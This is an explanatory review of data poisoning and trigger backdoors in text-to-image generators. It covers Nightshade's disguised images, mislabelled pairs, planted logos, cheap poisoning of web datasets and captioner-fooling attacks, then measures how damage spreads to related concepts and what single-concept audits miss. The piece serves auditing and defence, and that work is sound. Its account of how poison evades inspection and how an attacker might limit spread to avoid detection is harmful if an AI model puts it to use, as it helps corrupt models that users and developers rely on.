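# Detecting the spread of planted corruption from a targeted concept to related concepts in image generators

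## How planted training images corrupt a concept

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Midjourney, also called text-to-image models, produce pictures from written prompts. Developers train these models on millions or billions of captioned images, collected largely from the public web, so anyone who can publish an image has some chance of influencing what a future model draws. In data poisoning, someone plants altered images where a developer's collecting software will pick them up, and a model trained on them draws the wrong thing when a user asks for a particular subject.

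In the standard example, a model trained on planted images draws cats for the prompt "dog". A concept is any object or style that a prompt can name, such as "dog" or "cubism". Here "dog" is the targeted concept, "cat" is the destination concept, and each planted pair of image and caption is a poison sample. The damage often spreads to words that nobody targeted. The same model may also fail on "puppy" or "husky", which a tester who tries only "dog" will miss.

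### How a caption comes to steer a picture

Most of the generators that researchers have poisoned are diffusion models, which learn to draw by learning to remove noise. Training repeats one exercise over a great many image-caption pairs. The software compresses the image into a smaller grid of numbers and mixes in some random noise, and the network has to estimate what that noise was. It gets one hint, the caption, in the form of a text embedding: a list of numbers that a separate text encoder computes from the words. Prompts with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that lie close together. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Branding Attack*, a study of planted brand logos, give the quantity that training tries to make small. In slightly simplified notation it is

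L = E ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, τ(y))‖²

where ε is the noise that the software added, zₜ is the compressed image at noise level t, y is the caption, τ(y) is its text embedding and ε̂ is the network's estimate. E stands for the average over training pairs, noise levels and random draws. Whenever the estimate is off, training nudges the network's weights in the direction that would have made it less so.

To draw a new picture, the model starts from pure noise. It estimates the noise using the user's prompt as a hint, subtracts part of it, and repeats this until a clean picture remains. At every step, cross-attention layers compute how relevant each word of the prompt is to each region of the half-formed picture, and mix information from the most relevant words into that region. With "a dog on a red sofa", the regions that are turning into an animal take most of their information from "dog", and the regions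 around them from "red" and "sofa". Some newer models instead pass words and image regions through shared attention layers, which do the same job.

The formula does not account for whether a caption is true. If a network is repeatedly trained on images of cats captioned "a photo of a dog", it lowers its error by estimating the noise as if the underlying image showed a cat whenever it receives the "dog" embedding. When it later generates an image from that embedding, it removes noise in a way that moves the image toward a cat. Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago whose group has done much of the work on this subject, made the point in a lecture reported by University of Chicago Magazine: "Everything they know is fed to it with labels."

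### Why a few hundred images are enough

Shan, Zhao and their colleagues at the University of Chicago argued in 2023 that the effect of planted images depends on how much training material the targeted concept has, rather than on the size of the whole collection. A planted "dog" image competes only with the other training material about dogs. Most concepts have little material of their own, so a few hundred bad images can matter even in a collection of several hundred million.

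Two measures show how often a concept appears in LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of about 600 million image-caption pairs. Word frequency is the share of pairs whose caption contains the word. Semantic frequency also includes captions close to the concept in meaning, so a caption about a fantasy beast can count towards "dragon" without containing the word, and a dragon caption can count towards "fantasy". Over 92% of concepts had a word frequency below 0.04%, or fewer than 240,000 images each. Semantic frequencies were also low.

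Still, 240,000 is far more than a few hundred, so scarcity in the full collection cannot be the whole explanation. The team's test setup explains the rest. They poisoned four models, one of which was a diffusion model they trained from scratch on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions, a smaller public dataset. The other three (Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd) were already trained, and the team trained them further on 100,000 new pairs with the poison mixed in. For the model trained from scratch, a targeted concept had on average about 2,260 related clean images, so 500 poison samples made up a sizeable minority. The other models had already learned each concept from far more clean images. But at a word frequency of 0.04%, 100,000 new pairs contain only about forty captions with the targeted word, and a few hundred poison samples easily outnumber them.

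The experiments on finished models represent a developer updating an existing generator on a modest new batch of data, which is common. Such a generator is a much easier target than a model trained from scratch on billions of image-text pairs, so the low sample counts that made Nightshade famous need further testing before anyone applies them to training from scratch.

The simplest poison sample is a mislabelled pair, such as a cat photograph captioned "a photo of a dog". The Chicago team measured the failure rate, which is the share of generated images judged not to show the requested concept. Attack papers call this the attack success rate. The team used both human judges and CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match. In the model trained from scratch, 500 mislabelled pairs produced a failure rate of 82% according to the human judges and 77% according to CLIP, and 1,000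 pairs raised these to 98% and 92%. The finished models needed somewhat more pairs. About 85% of their images failed after 750 pairs, and over 90% after 1,000.

Experiments with logos are also consistent with the idea that poison works by outweighing the clean examples of one concept. Jang and colleagues blended a brand logo into a small specialised set of images, then fine-tuned SDXL on them, meaning that they trained the finished model a little further. When every training image contained the logo and no particular word was attached to it, 45% of the generated images contained the logo. When they put the logo only on backpacks, the rate was 48.5% with 5% of the training images poisoned, and 61% with 10% poisoned. A backpack is a natural place for a logo, which probably raised the rate in the second experiment, but the difference in how much poisoning was needed is still large.

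### Nightshade's disguised images

The weakness of mislabelled pairs is that anyone who looks at one can see that the caption is wrong. Shan conceded to Keegan (2023), in *Meet Nightshade*, that such pairs are "fairly easy to remove", since many automatic systems can spot the mismatch as well as people can.

Nightshade, a tool that the Chicago group released to the public in January 2024, gets around this by altering the picture and leaving the caption true. For example, it changes the pixels in a photograph of a dog too faintly for most viewers to notice, so a person checking the dataset sees a dog correctly captioned "dog". But the part of the generator that compresses images turns the altered photograph into numbers close to those for a cat. Training uses these compressed numbers, so the network learns to associate the word "dog" with cats, much as it would from a mislabelled pair.

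Each disguised image also has a stronger effect than a mislabelled one. Random cat photographs vary in pose, lighting and background, so their effects on a model partly cancel out, whereas Nightshade's images all push it towards much the same result. About 100 of them had the same effect as 500 to 1,000 mislabelled pairs. On the same four models, the failure rate for the targeted concept was 70–80% with 50 samples and over 84% with 200. These figures come from 2023 experiments, published at a security conference in 2024, and all four models are now old.

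### Newer models

In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran Nightshade-style poisoning on SDXL (July 2023) and Stable Diffusion 3.5 (October 2024) during fine-tuning, as a baseline for their own attack. Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses a transformer in place of the older network and is trained with flow matching, a relative of diffusion training. They chose six pairs, each consisting of an ordinary prompt word and a concept to plant under it. Three AI models that can interpret images judged each output, and an image counted as showing the planted concept if at least two of them agreed that it did.

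| Prompt word and planted concept | SDXL, clean | SDXL, poisoned | SD 3.5, clean | SD 3.5, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "traffic accident": blood | 3.1% | 43.8% | 4.7% | 84.4% |
| "attractive lady": black skin | 2.3% | 45.3% | 1.6% | 92.1% |
| "CEO": bald | 4.8% | 75.0% | 9.4% | 67.2% |
| "fruit": strawberry | 9.4% | 90.6% | 6.3% | 93.8% |
| "cat": anime style | 3.9% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 52.3% |
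| "old": eyeglasses | 26.6% | 89.1% | 7.8% | 62.5% |

Stable Diffusion 3.5's newer design gave no general protection. The planted concept appeared more often on it than on SDXL in four of the six cases, twice by a wide margin. When Duan and colleagues tracked the fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with 2% of the data poisoned, every planted concept had already risen above its clean rate after the first 128 of 768 poison samples.

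These percentages are not equivalent to the Chicago team's failure rates, because most of the six cases add something to the requested concept or narrow it. A strawberry is still a fruit, for example, and a bald CEO is still a CEO. The dog-to-cat attack replaces the concept altogether. The comparison is therefore good evidence that planted data can still change what an ordinary word produces in a 2024 model, but weaker evidence that it can make the model lose the concept.

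Jang and colleagues tested their logos on a wider range of model designs, again with every fine-tuning image poisoned and no trigger word. The logo appeared in 27.6% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 45.0% from SDXL and 23.9% from FLUX, a transformer-based model from 2024. They warn against ranking the models by these numbers, because the architectures and image resolutions differ.

Changes in how developers train may matter more than changes in architecture. Many now finish with a round of preference training, in which the model learns to produce images that people rate highly. Of the 14 models that Duan and colleagues surveyed, none from before May 2025 had explicitly reported this step, while every model since August 2025 with a public technical report had. Preference training on clean data can undo some of the damage from poisoning. When Duan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion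 3.5 so that it drew Donald Trump for prompts about a "joker", clean preference training gradually weakened the effect. But this is a single demonstration, and the clean training used a variety of "joker" prompts. A developer who did not know which word was corrupted would have no reason to concentrate on it, and general-purpose preference training may not repair a poisoned concept as well. The preference data can also be poisoned. With 2% of the preference pairs poisoned, the planted concept appeared in up to 96.9% of images, though the attack failed almost completely for anime-style cats on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

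Because web captions are often poor, many developers now use a vision-language model, an AI model that can describe pictures, to write new and more detailed ones. This should defeat attacks that simply pair an image with a false caption, since the developer discards that caption. But Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, altered images so that the captioning model wrote false captions for them. The attack succeeded over 73% of the time against commercial captioning services from Google and Microsoft, whose inner workings the researchers could not see. They also found that defences can work, but that an attacker who knows about them can often adapt. They expect attackers and developers to keep responding to each other, making training data worse and model development more expensive.

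### Ordinary words and trigger backdoors

Poisoning an ordinary word differs from planting a trigger backdoor, although attack papers often discuss the two together. A trigger backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen word or phrase. The attacker typically picks one that few users would type by accident and wants the model to behave normally otherwise, so an auditor can run thousands of everyday prompts and see nothing wrong. If "dog" is poisoned, however, the model fails for every user who asks for a picture of a dog.

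Jang and colleagues also distinguish backdoors from poisoning by the access each requires. Many backdoor methods need the model's weights or some control over how it runs, while a poisoner only needs to get images into the training data. The two overlap, because poisoned data can also plant a trigger. In one of their tests, the trigger was "4K, high quality", a stock phrase that many users habitually add to prompts, and the logo appeared 45.5% of the time when 5% of the training images were poisoned. Duan and colleagues use the word "trigger" for everyday terms such as "fruit" and "cat". For someone testing a model, the useful distinction is whether normal prompts will bring out the behaviour. They will if the trigger is "fruit", but if it is a secret code phrase, the auditor has to find the phrase first.

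The main logo attack fits neither category because it has no trigger and no targeted concept. Jang and colleagues also found that a clean model trained on the poisoned model's output generated images containing the logos.

### Who plants such images

Nightshade is intended mainly for artists. Shan described the motive to Keegan as a "power asymmetry" in which companies take artists' work for training data and individual artists have almost no means of stopping them. MediaNama (2024) quoted the developers at the launch as saying that they did not want to break models but "to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data", so that paying for licences becomes the better option. Zhao made the same argument to Scientific American, and said that hundreds of thousands of people had downloaded Nightshade. By June 2025, Nightshade and Glaze, the group's companion tool against the imitation of an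 artist's style, had been downloaded almost nine million times in total, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025). Download counts are only a rough guide to how many altered images are online, and are even less reliable for estimating how many end up in a training set. One artist told Scientific American that processing a single picture can take hours.

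Shan has also argued that artists win even if companies learn to filter out the altered images, because the companies then don't train on them. This is true only if the companies discard the images they detect. The University of Cambridge reported that LightShed, a later tool from other researchers, identified Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy and could then remove the alteration, which would let a company train on the restored images.

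Companies might poison image generators for their own purposes. Keegan raised two examples from the Chicago team's paper: a carmaker could try to make its own cars appear whenever someone asks for "luxury cars", and a film studio could try to replace its characters with generic ones. Shan accepted that there might be misuse and "collateral damage", but thought it was worth it to give artists a way to fight back.

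A saboteur could use the same method as an artist, and getting access to the training data may not be hard. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) examined LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million image-caption pairs, and found that $1,000 would buy enough of the web domains hosting its images to mount an attack. The attacker could replace the images but not the captions. In a local simulation, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, was enough to make the trained model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. The model was a version of CLIP, which labels images rather than generating them, so the experiment is better evidence of how easily an outsider can tamper with the data than of how an image generator would respond.

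Whether spread helps the person planting the images depends on their goal. Nightshade's designers present it as an advantage because it stops users from getting around the damage by rewording a prompt. If only the word "dog" were damaged, users could type "puppy" or "husky" instead, and the company behind the model would have little reason to pay for licensed images. Spread is a problem for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2025) studied poisoning that makes harmless prompts such as "a photo of a cat" produce unsafe images, and found that the effect also reached prompts the attacker had not targeted, which made the attack easier to notice. Such an attacker has good reason to look for ways to limit the spread, so an auditor cannot count on a poisoned model showing as much of it as Nightshade's designers want.

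## How far the damage reaches and what testing one concept misses

Most of what researchers know about how much corruption spreads comes from one set of experiments, which the Chicago group ran on SDXL in 2023. Shan's doctoral dissertation, *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem* (2025), reports the results, using the group's term "bleed-through" for the effect.

### Damage by distance from the targeted concept

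To decide how close two concepts are, the team compared their text embeddings. If a and b are the embeddings of two concepts, the distance between them is the ordinary straight-line distance, extended to as many dimensions as an embedding has numbers:

d(a, b) = √Σᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²

From "dog", the distance is 1.9 to "puppy", 3.5 to "husky" and 6.2 to "wolf".

The team poisoned SDXL with Nightshade images for one targeted concept, then prompted it for untargeted concepts and used CLIP to evaluate the results. The table gives average failure rates for 100, 200 and 300 poison samples. The number of concepts in each band is also an average, because some targeted concepts have more close neighbours than others.

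| Distance from the targeted concept | Concepts in the band | Failure rate, 100 samples | 200 samples | 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the targeted concept) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3.0 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3.0 to 6.0 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6.0 to 9.0 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9.0 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The figures in the original table show failures falling as distance grows, and Shan describes the same trend. The table's caption wrongly states the reverse.

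With 200 poison samples, images of the five nearest concepts, including "puppy", failed almost as often as images of the targeted one. In the next nearest group, which includes "husky", 79% of images failed. In the group after that, which includes "wolf", 36% failed.

Adding more poison samples mostly increases the damage to concepts further from the target. Between 100 and 300 samples, the failure rate rose by 12 points for the targeted concept, where it was already high, and by 33 points for concepts at a distance of 6 to 9. Someone who tracked only "dog" would see the rate rise from 96% to 97% between 200 and 300 samples, and might conclude that the last 100 samples had almost no effect.

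Concepts at a distance of more than 9 from the target failed 5–6% of the time. That looks like ordinary error, because CLIP also rejected up to 8% of the images that clean models generated for the targeted concepts. But the table doesn't give clean-model figures for each distance band, and ordinary error may well be higher close to the target, because an automatic judge is more likely to confuse a husky with a malamute than a dog with a boat. Such error could explain some of the failures among close neighbours, but not their increase as the team added poison.

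Another reason the rates probably understate the harm is that CLIP accepted some incoherent images, such as a dog with six legs. Human raters found only 40% of the accepted images of targeted concepts usable with 25 poison samples, and 20% with 50.

Small differences between the figures should not carry much weight, because in a separate test of SDXL with 200 samples, the targeted concept failed 91% of the time rather than 96%. The drop from one band to the next is usually much larger than this five-point difference.

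### Damage by association

Some concepts are associated in people's minds and in captions without being close in meaning. A dragon is a creature and fantasy art is a genre, and their text embeddings are far apart, but a lot of fantasy art has dragons in it.

The team poisoned "fantasy art" with 200 samples and tried prompts that did not mention it. The model drew the wrong thing for "a dragon", "a castle in the Lord of the Rings" and "a painting by Michael Whelan", a well-known fantasy artist. It still drew "a chair", "a castle" and "a painting by Van Gogh" correctly. These served as controls, which are concepts far from the targeted one that show how often a model fails anyway. The two castle prompts are the most informative comparison, because both describe the same kind of building and the model failed only on the one with a fantasy setting. These are example images without failure rates,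 so they show that this kind of damage happens but not how often.

In a larger test, the Chicago team poisoned art styles and then used prompts that named artists who worked in those styles, but not the styles themselves. The test covered 195 artists and 28 styles. With 200 poison samples, over 91% of the images failed, which is close to the 94% for the five nearest concepts in the distance table.

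Shan found that mislabelled pairs corrupted art styles more easily than objects, and suggested that this is because a style covers the whole picture while an object covers only part of it. The artist result is therefore weak evidence about objects that merely tend to appear together, such as a dog and a lead.

The attacker also has some control over how far the damage spreads. It spread further when the Chicago team drew poison captions from neighbouring concepts as well. The distance table therefore describes one way of choosing captions, and another attacker's poison could spread more or less widely in the same model.

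### Damage to the destination concept

Poisoning can also damage the concept that the corrupted model draws in place of the targeted one. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, imitated Nightshade with 100 mislabelled pet photographs, using "dog" as the targeted concept and "cat" as its replacement. Between the clean model and the poisoned one, the text embeddings of dog prompts changed most, those of cat prompts changed less but consistently, and those of unrelated prompts hardly changed. The poisoned model's images for cat prompts also matched those prompts less well, as measured by CLIP.

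Chen and Zhu's experiment does not replicate the Chicago results, because it did not cover "puppy" or "husky". The "target-relevant" prompts in their charts are the ones about cats, since "target" in backdoor research usually means what the attacker wants the model to draw.

Damage to a destination concept would not show up in the Chicago table. The team picked destinations at random from a list of clearly different concepts, so most of them probably fell in the furthest band. If one of the 1,929 concepts in that band failed every time, the band's average would rise by only about 0.05 percentage points.

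Chen and Zhu also examined trigger backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found a similar effect. One attack altered the text encoder so that a trigger character in the prompt produced a black-and-white picture. Without the trigger, the model became worse at black-and-white pictures and sometimes produced a colour image for the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat". On average, the embeddings of prompts about black-and-white photography changed 9.4 times as much as those of control prompts. The ratio was 3.2 for a backdoor that produced blurry pictures and 1.5 for one that produced dogs.

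For the dog backdoor, CLIP scores for how well images matched their prompts did not differ significantly between related and control prompts (p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu argue that the worst-affected related prompts were still damaged, but the evidence is thin, because the gap was small among the worst 5% of prompts and the control prompts did slightly worse at the most extreme 1%. They also tested a lighter backdoor that changes nothing in the encoder except the embedding of a single placeholder word, and it did little harm to related prompts. Because some planted changes barely spread, an auditor who finds related concepts undamaged has not shown that the model is clean.

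### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the distance measurements on a model from 2025 or 2026. Shan's August 2025 dissertation includes no model newer than SDXL. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes spread from "dog" to "wolf" and "puppy", but cites the Chicago group's own evaluation for it. Duan and colleagues tested their Nightshade-style attack on Stable Diffusion 3.5, but scored it only on prompts containing the targeted words. The model Chen and Zhu name, Stable Diffusion 1.4, is from 2022.

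The evidence that spread occurs is therefore stronger than the evidence for its size. At least one other paper, *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, independently reports it, but the failure rates by distance still come from one model. Many newer generators also use different text encoders, whose embeddings have their own scale, so a distance of 3 or 6 in SDXL has no particular meaning in those generators. The general pattern, with closer concepts suffering more, is more likely to hold across generators than any of the specific numbers.

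### How much of the damage is outside the targeted concept

The distance table gives a rate for each band, but the bands differ enormously in size. To compare them, suppose a tester asks the model with 300 poison samples for one image of each of the 2,000 concepts. About 6% of images fail even for distant concepts, so subtracting 6% from each rate leaves a rough estimate of the failures that the poison caused:

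| Distance from the targeted concept | Calculation | Expected excess failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the targeted concept) | 1 × (97% − 6%) | 0.9 |
| Up to 3.0 | 5 × (96% − 6%) | 4.5 |
| 3.0 to 6.0 | 13 × (88% − 6%) | 10.7 |
| 6.0 to 9.0 | 52 × (55% − 6%) | 25.5 |
| Over 9.0 | 1,929 × (6% − 6%) | 0 |

The concepts outside the target account for about 41 excess failures, compared with 0.9 for the target. More than 60% of those 41 come from concepts at a distance of 6 to 9, which the model still draws correctly nearly half the time. A user who gets a bad picture of one of these concepts may try again without suspecting anything.

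The same calculation for 100 poison samples, with a 5% floor, gives 0.8 excess failures for the targeted concept and about 21 across other concepts. For 200 samples, it gives 0.9 and about 30. Tripling the poison therefore roughly doubled the damage to other concepts, but testing only the targeted concept would barely have shown the change.

The estimate of 41 could be too high, because the 6% floor may be too low for concepts that are hard to distinguish with CLIP. Even under the deliberately harsh assumption that every failure at 100 samples is ordinary error, the increase from 100 to 300 samples leaves about 21 excess failures outside the target.

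The estimate could also be too low, because subtracting the whole 6% removes any damage to distant but associated concepts, such as "a dragon" in a model poisoned for "fantasy art". The furthest band is so large that a real rise of one percentage point would mean another 19 failures. The published rate rises from 5% to 6% between 200 and 300 samples, although rounding could explain nearly all of that.

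The calculation also counts every concept equally. People probably ask for dogs much more often than for hounds, so a count weighted by use would give the targeted concept a larger share.

### Why spread helps a blind search

Spread helps an auditor who does not know which concept someone targeted. If the auditor tests 50 of the 2,000 concepts, chosen at random, the chance of including the targeted one is 2.5%. If the poison had damaged only that concept, the audit would almost certainly find nothing.

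With spread, there are more damaged concepts to hit. Each has a 97.5% chance of being left out, so the chance of including at least one of k damaged concepts is roughly

1 − 0.975ᵏ

There are 19 concepts within a distance of 6, counting the target, so the chance of testing at least one of them is about 38%. Within a distance of 9 there are 71, and the chance rises to about 83%. An auditor would have to test 1,900 concepts for a 95% chance of including the target, but only about 80 for a 95% chance of including at least one concept within a distance of 9.

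An auditor who tests a damaged concept still has to notice the damage. With one image per concept, an audit of 50 concepts would produce about three ordinary failures and, on average, one more caused by the poison, which the auditor couldn't confidently tell from the others. Generating several images of each concept makes the difference clearer, because a concept that fails about half the time stands out against the ordinary failure rate of 6%. Lighter poisoning is harder to spot. With 100 poison samples, concepts at a distance of 6 to 9 failed only 22% of the time, and most of the 71 concepts are in that range.

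Spread can expose a targeted concept that is missing from the auditor's list. A list without "dog" may still include "husky" or "wolf", and corruption in either gives the auditor a reason to check "dog". If the attacker limits the spread, the auditor loses this advantage and the odds of detection fall back towards 2.5%.

### What a test of one concept misses

An auditor who suspects "dog" can confirm the suspicion by testing that word, but will learn very little about how far the damage reaches. More varied prompts do not help much, because they still test only the targeted concept, which is the first row of the distance table. Shan tested each targeted concept in SDXL with 320 prompts that put the concept in new settings, viewed it from other angles, gave it odd colours or drew it in various artists' styles. With 200 poison samples, the failure rate was between 89% and 91% for every type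 of prompt.

Broad tests that average over many subjects can miss the damage as well. If a tester gave all 2,000 concepts equal weight, the average failure rate for the model with 300 poison samples would be about 8%. The Chicago team saw rates up to about that level in clean models, though they tested those on a smaller set of concepts. Chen and Zhu make the same argument about standard benchmarks, where so few prompts involve concepts near an attack that the damage barely changes the average. They suggest testing many prompts close to the suspected concept instead.

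After Duan and colleagues poisoned the preference data of SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, two standard scores for prompt matching and appeal changed by no more than 0.6% on 1,920 general prompts. A standard measure of image quality improved slightly. These reassuring averages support their conclusion that the models still worked for most users, but give little information about prompts closely related to the poisoned words.

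Testing one word is also a poor way to check a repair. A developer who learns that "dog" is broken might use concept editing, which changes how the model responds to a chosen word and is meant to leave everything else alone. The repaired model could then pass every test on "dog" and still draw cats for "husky". Chen and Zhu argue that defences that edit out a backdoor's trigger have this problem because they leave the embeddings of all other prompts about where the attack put them. They infer this from how the methods work and do not measure a repaired model. They propose realigning the whole text encoder with a clean reference model on a diverse set of prompts, which is only possible if the developer still has a clean model.

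Retraining on clean dog pictures might do better, because clean examples could spread to neighbouring concepts as poison does. Shan found some support for this. The more clean images the model had seen of a concept and its relatives, the more poison the team needed to corrupt it, at a steady ratio of about 2%. But the clean data would have to be relevant. When the team took a Stable Diffusion 2 model poisoned with 500 samples and trained it on 200,000 more clean pairs chosen at random, the targeted concept still failed 84% of the time. Clean preference training weakened Duan and colleagues' "joker" attack, but they tracked the recovery only on joker prompts, so it remains unclear whether a related word such as "clown" would also have recovered.

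Instead of repairing the model, a company might block the word "dog" in prompts. This would block the one prompt a tester would try, but anyone who typed "puppy" would still get a cat. By the estimate above for 300 poison samples, the targeted concept accounts for only about 2% of the excess failures, so blocking it would leave the rest. Automatically replacing "dog" with "big puppy", an example Shan gives, would not help much either.

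Filters that check finished images are unlikely to catch the rest, because they screen for unsafe content and a picture of a cat is harmless. Duan and colleagues ran two such filters on the output of their poisoned models. One stopped 149 of 159 images containing blood, but neither lowered the rate by more than 2.7 percentage points for any of the other five planted concepts, which included strawberries and eyeglasses.

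Deleting every training pair with "dog" in the caption and retraining would remove standard poison samples, along with most of the clean pictures of dogs. It would miss poison samples that the attacker captioned with neighbouring concepts, such as a disguised image captioned "a husky in the snow".

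## Why related concepts are damaged too

A poison sample captioned "a photo of a dog" can also damage "puppy" because an image generator uses the same network for every prompt. Training it to draw cats for one prompt also changes what it draws for others. Researchers disagree mainly about what makes two concepts related, and the answer affects which concepts an auditor should expect to find damaged.

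### Words with similar embeddings

The most common explanation is that related words have similar text embeddings, so the network receives nearly the same input for each. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* attributes the spread to "shared structure in embedding space".

A simplified piece of the network shows how this would work. Each cross-attention layer multiplies the text embedding by a grid of learned numbers. Call the embedding of "dog" e and the grid W, so that the layer passes on We. When a poison sample captioned "dog" produces an error, one step of training changes the grid by

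ΔW = −η g eᵀ

where η is the size of the step and g records how the error responds to changes in the layer's output. The same step changes the layer's output for "puppy", whose embedding is e′, by

ΔW e′ = −η g (e · e′)

The output for "puppy" therefore moves in the same direction as the output for "dog". How far it moves depends on e · e′, the dot product of the two embeddings, which is large when they point the same way. A real generator has many layers, a separate embedding for each word of the prompt and a more elaborate training rule, so the formula is only a guide. But it shows how poisoning "dog" can also damage the output for "puppy", even if no poison caption mentions puppies.

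The formula also implies that the change slightly affects the output for almost every word. The output for "truck" shifts too, unless the dot product is exactly zero. In ordinary training, clean pictures of trucks counteract that shift.

Damage can spread to related concepts even if the embeddings don't change. Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* that developers usually keep the text encoder fixed while they train the rest of a generator. Chen and Zhu's imitation of Nightshade shifted the embeddings, so the damage in their experiment could also have begun in the encoder.

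The best evidence for this explanation is that SDXL's failure rates fall steadily as embedding distance grows. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), which first reported those rates, also compared how easily 15 objects could be poisoned. The number of clean captions that contained an object's name or were about closely related concepts was a better predictor than the number that contained the name, as one would expect if related words share weights.

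When the same team also drew poison captions from neighbouring concepts, the failure rate with 100 samples rose from 69% to 78% for concepts at a distance of 3 to 6, and from 22% to 32% at 6 to 9. Beyond 9 it stayed at 5%. Part of the increase must come from the new captions poisoning those concepts directly, so the result is weaker support than it looks.

Poisoning one concept does not always visibly damage others in the same broad category. When Ding and colleagues poisoned "fish" so that Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew bicycles instead, the model still drew a recognisable bird for "a photo of bird".

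### Concepts that the model draws alike

Two prompts can also be related because the model draws similar pictures for them. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, by a team led from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, measures relatedness this way. The team trained Stable Diffusion 2 on 20 variants of a hateful meme, each captioned "a photo of a cat". They did this separately for each of four memes, including their main example, an antisemitic caricature known as the Happy Merchant. They then generated 100 images for each of four prompts, for a photo of a cat, a dog, a truck or an airplane. The team targeted only the cat prompt, but the other three also produced images resembling the caricature.

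To find out how closely the model related these concepts before the attack, the team went back to the clean version. They generated 100 images for each prompt and compared every image for one prompt with every image for the other:

S(q, t) = (1 / (|I_q| |I_t|)) Σᵢ Σⱼ sim(E(xᵢ), E(xⱼ))

I_q and I_t are the two sets of images, xᵢ is an image in I_q, and xⱼ is an image in I_t. E is an image encoder from BLIP, a model that links images with text, and it turns each image into a list of numbers, or vector. The function sim is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. With 100 images per prompt, S is an average over 10,000 comparisons, and the team averaged S over five runs.

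Truck was the concept least similar to cat, at 60.49%. The team measured the damage to each concept by how closely its images resembled the meme after the attack. Concepts with lower S were damaged less, for all four memes and whether the target was "cat" or "dog". The order also held in a lighter attack with five poison images, which the team tested on cartoon cats, dogs, trucks and airplanes.

The CISPA team treats 60.49% as high enough to explain why trucks were affected at all. But a score of about 60% may mean very little resemblance. After an attack with only five images of a frog meme, the model's output for "cat" still included real cats, yet scored 52.85% for similarity to the frog. The consistent ordering is better evidence, although it rests on only a handful of concepts. A dog is also closer to a cat than a truck is on almost any measure, including the meaning of the words, and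 the experiment did not test whether similar pictures predict damage better than similar embeddings do.

The damage also showed up on everyday prompts. The team generated images for 2,000 captions from a standard collection of photographs and calculated FID, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. Poisoning "cat" with the caricature raised FID from 40.4 to 91.9, and poisoning "dog" raised it to 84.7. In the lighter attack, FID stayed within four points of the clean model's score, but images from related cartoon prompts still picked up features such as the frog's red lips. An auditor relying on FID would have caught the broad damage but could easily have missed these narrower changes.

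Shan and colleagues suggest why poison might spread between concepts with similar pictures. Generators form the broad features of an image first, such as a medium-sized animal, and then refine them into a dog. Poison aimed at "dog" could disturb those broad features and so affect other concepts that depend on them. This would link concepts that look alike even if the words for them have little in common.

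### Why poisoning "cat" damaged trucks in one experiment but not another

The CISPA result seems to conflict with Nightshade's distance test, in which distant concepts showed little beyond ordinary error. The two experiments trained their models very differently:

| | CISPA experiment | Nightshade distance test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Stable Diffusion 2 | SDXL |
| Poison samples | 20 | 100 to 300 |
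| Clean pairs in the same training | None | About 100,000 |
| Poison captions | One sentence, repeated | Varied captions from the web |
| Sign of damage | Images resemble the planted meme | CLIP does not recognise the requested concept |

The CISPA team trained the model on the same 20 images 40 times. Each pass shifted the model's output for "cat" towards the meme and its output for other words part of the way too, and there were no clean pictures of trucks to correct the drift. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of loss catastrophic forgetting. In the Nightshade test, poison made up at most about 0.3% of the training data, or 0.6% if the clean set held 50,000 pairs, the figure in the paper's appendix. The rest of the data kept training the model on what other things looked like.

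The CISPA team's follow-up supports this account. When they added one clean photograph of a dog to the 20 poison images, the dog, truck and airplane prompts all recovered, while "cat" still produced the meme. FID fell from 91.9 to 49.4. Adding ten clean images of a cartoon car helped much less, and the dog prompt still produced images with 80% similarity to the meme. Clean data therefore seems to protect mainly the concepts close to it, and a random sample of 100,000 web images includes images close to most concepts. The poison for "dog" can still damage "puppy" because it affects that concept almost at full strength, and a sample of that size contains few clean pictures of puppies to counteract it.

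An experiment by Ding and colleagues also suggests that the share of clean data matters. They took a generator trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labelled classes of image, and trained it further on 5,000 pairs from 100 of those classes. They then used a separate classifier to check whether the generated images showed the right class. Accuracy was 73.5% after training on only clean pairs. On the unpoisoned classes, it was 72.4% when 10% of the pairs were mislabelled, 56.7% when half were, and 19.0% when all were. The number of poisoned classes rose along with the share of poison, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. But the last case resembles the CISPA set-up in that the further training included no clean data, and in both the damage reached concepts that nobody had targeted.

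The repeated caption may also have contributed. Every poison caption read "a photo of a cat" and the test prompts changed only the last word, so the model could have linked the meme partly to "a photo of a". That can't be the whole explanation, because FID also rose on everyday captions with varied wording. The amount of damage found also depends on how each team measured it. A truck with a few features of the meme would count as damaged in the CISPA experiment, but CLIP might still recognise it as a truck.

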